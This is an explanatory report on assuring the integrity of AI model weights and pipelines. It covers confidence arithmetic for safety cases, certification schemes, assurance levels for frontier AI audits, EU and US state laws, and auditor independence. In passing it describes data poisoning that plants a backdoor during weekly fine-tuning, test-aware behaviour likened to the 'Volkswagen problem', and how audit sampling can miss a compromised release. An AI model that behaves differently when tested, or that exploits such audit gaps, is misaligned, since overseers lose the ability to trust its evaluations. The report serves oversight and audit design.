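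Bloomfield and Rushby's reply deals with the worst cases, but their method can produce the odd result that adding evidence lowers confidence. In one example, testing alone gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code. An automated analysis of the code gives 90%, and assessors are 90% sure that the two kinds of evidence are diverse enough. The combined confidence is 89.5%, lower than from testing alone. Assessors could avoid this by using the rule for overlapping evidence, which gives at least 95%, but they would have to notice the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby also offer no experiment showing that assessors' numbers are trustworthy, which was Graydon and Holloway's main demand.

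Research on AI safety cases has not met that demand either. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tried to make estimates more consistent with a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes estimates through a structured process. Language models played all the experts, so others could repeat the process and read the reasoning. Repeatability is useful but not enough because, as Graydon and Holloway remark, a method that always reported "medium confidence" would also be repeatable. The AI paper reports that quantification was challenging and argues that the main benefit of attempting it was a better case. It also notes that car and aircraft makers have standards for how much assurance is enough, while developers of the most advanced AI have to decide for themselves.

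### The delivered weights

The hypothetical developer claims that, for twelve months, the weights each customer loads are identical to the file the developer's training run wrote. Suppose an outside auditor has now replayed the last segment of training, and both customers have tested their loading software with 300 random changes and one chosen change in each weight file. The table separates measurements from judgments.

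| Item | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Digests of the trained and signed files | Match | Measured |
| Auditor's replay of the last segment | Match | Measured |
| Altered copies rejected by each customer | 330 of 330 | Measured |
| Share of random changes that the software misses | Below 1% | Calculated by the rule of three |
| The signed file is the one the run wrote | 95% | Judgement |
| The file on a customer's disk is the signed one | 99% | Judgement |
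| The customer's server loads only that file all year | 97% | Judgement |

The 1% bound covers random changes to today's software, but the judgement in the last row also has to cover deliberate attacks and a year of software updates. The bound therefore doesn't justify 99% confidence in that row.

All the steps must hold, and the last two must hold at both companies. If the doubts are independent, confidence in the whole claim is 0.95 × 0.99² × 0.97², or about 88%. Adding up the doubts gives at least 87% without assuming independence, so the assumption hardly matters here. If both customers run the same loading software and any failure would affect both, the last doubt counts only once and the result is 90%. A Bayesian network would show that shared cause. Counting defeaters gives two resolved out of two, which looks better than any of these figures but covers only the defeaters that people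 have raised.

The calculation is most useful for deciding what to do next. Without the auditor's replay, the developer might be only 80% sure that nobody swapped the file before signing. Confidence in the whole claim would then be 74%, and even perfect loading software would raise it only to 78%, so the replay adds more confidence than any number of further altered copies could. But the 88% is only as reliable as the judgements behind it. An assessor who entered 90% instead of 97% in the last row would get 75%. Customers should therefore ask for the whole table and the reasons for each judgement, because they may know better than the developer how often their own loading software changes.

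## Certification and independent audit

Most customers cannot estimate their confidence in a pipeline line by line, so they rely on somebody else's conclusion. A certificate is a formal statement by an accountable body that a defined object met a defined standard. To use one, a customer needs to know five things: the object, the standard, who assessed it, what evidence the assessor saw, and how long the result holds. "ISO certified" on a website answers none of them fully. A complete statement about the invented developer might read:

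From January to June, an accounting firm tested samples of the access approvals and signing logs for the developer's weight store against a published list of 60 controls and found that the controls worked.

The statement covers only one weight store, not the training data or the copies that the two licensed customers hold. It is also easy to overlook what evidence supports the statement, because an assessor could report that a control "was met" after either reading the access policy or trying to break in.

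### What existing certificates cover

A model developer can already obtain several certificates and similar reports.

| Scheme | Object | Assessor | Period | Main gap for a model developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Controls over a system whose boundary the company draws | Accounting firm | A past period, often six to twelve months | No criteria written for weights, poisoning or backdoors |
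| ISO/IEC 27001 | The company's way of managing information security | Certification body | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits | Whether the controls would stop a particular attacker |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's way of managing AI, including data quality and provenance | Certification body | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits | Whether a particular model is sound |
| HITRUST AI security assessment | A deployed AI system, with up to 44 AI-specific requirements | Outside assessor, whose work HITRUST reviews | One or two years | Much of how the supplier trained the model |

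A SOC 2 audit produces a report, not a certificate, because the accountant gives an opinion on the company's own description of its system. A developer could describe only its online service and leave out the training cluster. The report would be accurate but would give little evidence of whether anyone could steal a checkpoint. ISO/IEC 27001 gives the company similar discretion, since it assesses its own risks and explains in a "statement of applicability" which controls it has left out. A customer should ask for that statement as well as the certificate.

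*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes conventional security audits of this kind as mature and widely adopted, but reports that outside assessment of AI-specific security, such as protections for model weights, is far less developed. Conventional security still matters, as the LastPass breach showed.

### Weekly fine-tuning

Suppose a developer gets a three-year ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, then fine-tunes its model on new documents and releases it every week. It will release about 156 models before the certificate expires. In week 20, a batch containing 250 hostile documents gets through screening, even though staff follow every procedure and sign the result. The certificate rightly remains valid because it covers the process, which has not changed, but the model released that week may have a backdoor.

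A certificate for the model itself would tie a test result to the cryptographic hash of the model file. The certificate would remain true of that file, but the developer would replace the file within a week, so an assessment that takes three weeks would always describe a model that customers had stopped using.

The process can also change between audits. If the developer switches to a new data-cleaning program in week 30, the certification body may not look at it for months. Sampling releases is of limited help, for the same reason that sampling training segments fails to catch a single false one. An auditor who examines five of the year's 52 releases at random has a 90% chance of missing the one that skipped its checks.

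The most workable arrangement is probably for the auditor to certify the release gate and check that nobody can bypass it, and for the gate to issue a signed record for each week's file that customers' software can verify. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for whole audits, which they call live certification. Each audit conclusion would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and the certificate would be downgraded automatically when one of them changed materially. Auditors would review slow-changing areas such as governance once or twice a year, review training runs and incidents as they happen, and monitor settings continuously.

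Nobody has agreed on what counts as a material change. Too strict a threshold would cost a developer that releases a model every week its certificate each time, while too loose a threshold would let 156 small changes add up to a very different model without triggering a review. Comparing each new model with the last one audited, instead of with last week's, would at least detect the accumulated change.

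### Assurance levels for audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* also grades audits, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The AALs therefore resemble the Common Criteria's levels more than RAND's, and an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's security is very poor. The paper's lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI and has since founded AVERI, a non-profit institute that campaigns for independent audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

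| Level | Access | Auditor and independence | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | One small team that discloses conflicts of interest | Gaps between documents and practice, and any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Some model internals, samples of training logs, past incidents, staff interviews | Accredited auditors with cooling-off periods and varied income | Problems in areas nobody sampled, and hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
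| AAL-3 | All weights, training data and detailed logs, with authority to examine anything | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the developer | Very sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

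Brundage and colleagues give these cost estimates with "very high uncertainty". The time needed also grows, from a few weeks at AAL-1 to several years at AAL-3.

The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, because auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 assume that the company is not deceiving them. At the hypothetical developer, an AAL-2 auditor reading the logs would miss a swap of the final weights, but an AAL-3 auditor could demand a replay of the last training segment to check for one.

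For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues envision training logs with cryptographic "proof of training". They thought this level might be ready by early 2027 if investment began soon. That looks optimistic, given the limits of proof-of-learning and exact replay.

The levels also reflect how much of the company an auditor examines. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which auditors draw a wrong conclusion about a company from a correct finding about one part of it. For example, auditors may find that a public interface is well protected and conclude that the company is secure, even though the training cluster behind the interface is exposed.

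AAL-1 is the highest level that current practice reaches. One of the first examples was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR saw an unredacted version, so it could comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. Most evaluators get much less access, usually querying the model as any other user would, and seldom for more than a few weeks. Under heavy load, the provider may switch to a quantised or weaker model without telling them, so they cannot be sure which model file they tested. The specialist organisations probably employ only a few hundred people full-time on this work.

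Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. Several of them work for organisations that carry out or insure AI assessments, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. However, they acknowledge that the upper two levels are not yet feasible.

### What the law requires

| Rules | Who they cover | Security duty | Who checks |
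|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Adequate protection of the model and its physical infrastructure | European Commission |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | Independent auditor from 2028, and the attorney general |
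| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers as in Illinois | Much the same framework | Attorney general, with no compulsory audit |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | None for developers | State agency |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls | External auditor, with no legal enforcement |

None of the compulsory rules for developers apply to the hypothetical developer. If its ten million documents average 1,000 tokens, one pass of fine-tuning takes about 4 × 10²¹ operations. Illinois also counts the original training, but even if that used 15 trillion tokens, the total would be only about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer's customers will have to get assurance through contracts.

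A voluntary code of practice explains the duty that the EU's AI Act places on developers, who can follow the code to show that they comply. Signatories must state which attackers their security should withstand, including insiders and non-state outsiders. This is close to RAND's SL3. The security commitment is aimed at theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release, so it does little about poisoned data. It also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anybody can download. Brundage and colleagues note that the code requires independent external evaluations only as far as signatories can find qualified assessors, which could be a large exception while there are so few assessors. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

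Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer does not choose the examiner, but the Commission must first decide to investigate, whereas an annual audit happens whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

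Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits and is, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the first US law to mandate third-party audits of large AI developers. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates sought the same requirement in California and New York but failed in both states. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, two years later than Illinois does, to give the new auditing profession time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

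The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) leaves three gaps that matter for pipeline security. First, it sets no minimum level of protection. A developer must describe how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer or modification, and then follow that description. An auditor could truthfully find that a developer had complied with a framework designed to stop only amateur attackers, although the auditor's report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

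The second gap is that the integrity of training data is not one of the framework's ten topics. The third gap is in incident reporting. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but theft of the weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum first fine is about the price of one AAL-2 audit. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same penalties but does not require an audit. The law firm Akerman observes that neither New York nor California has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks.

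California has instead begun to regulate auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria, by January 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. Developers don't have to hire an auditor, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly rules out making an audit a condition of developing or running a model in the state. The invented developer could still choose to use one, since the law isn't limited to the largest models.

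Federal measures are voluntary so far. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes an executive order that set up a voluntary regime for frontier models and left the director of the National Security Agency to set the computing-power threshold at which a model is covered. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that no law requires them to follow. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

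### Auditors who depend on their clients

Illinois and California both let a developer pay its auditor, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That removes the most direct conflict of interest, but the developer still chooses the auditor, who may want the contract again next year. The version of AB 1405 that CalMatters reproduces adds some protection by barring auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while they are auditing it.

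An auditor's business ties to a client can compromise its independence. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm was sometimes checking work it had helped design. Other professions consider independence threatened when one client supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor would need at least seven equally large clients to keep each below 15%, and at least 11 to keep them below 10%. A firm that audits only frontier developers may not find that many.

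The best evidence on independent audits comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Under that system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was about 59%. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then polluted less.

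The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Smoke is also much easier to measure a second time than the security of a training cluster. Even so, the experiment is a serious warning for Illinois, whose audit provisions do not include random assignment, a central fund or repeat checks. Brundage and colleagues want progress towards other ways of paying auditors, such as through insurers or an industry levy, but do not yet recommend one.

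### Secrecy and false comfort

Outsiders will see only part of what these audits find. An Illinois developer must publish its auditor's report within 30 days, but may redact trade secrets and anything that would harm its security. State officials who ask for the report receive it subject to the same redactions. Allowing redactions is reasonable because a full list of weaknesses would help a thief, but it could also let a careless audit go unnoticed.

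Inspecting the auditors would help more than wider publication. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that inspects US accounting firms. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", under which the government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers.

Critics also worry that a weak audit is worse than none because people will trust it. The California Chamber of Commerce made this argument against AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, its witness said that a registry without clear standards for auditors would lead to questionable audits and "breed distrust". Supporters replied that businesses could not function without audited accounts. But the public tends to believe that a financial audit rules out fraud, while the auditor promises only reasonable assurance,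 and audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate deception. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss such deception as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose engines detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them.

An audit that gives false assurance does the most harm if it also protects the developer in court. Under a full safe harbour, passing an audit would shield a company from liability, so the company would have an incentive to find the most lenient auditor. California's SB 813 avoids this by making an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, so a court can still consider how good the audit was.

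The main argument for audits is that even an AAL-1 auditor has access to information that customers and journalists can't get. Without audits, outsiders have to rely on a developer's own account of its security or on anonymous sources, like those behind the ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic in December. One audit can also serve thousands of customers, none of whom could afford their own or would get permission to carry it out.

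The other promised benefit is comparability, which the present laws do less to provide. From 2028, two developers in Illinois could both publish a finding that they "substantially complied", even if one framework is meant to stop intelligence services and the other only petty criminals. To compare them, a reader would have to check each framework for the attacker the company had in mind. Illinois could fix this fairly easily by requiring every framework to name that attacker, as the EU code already does.
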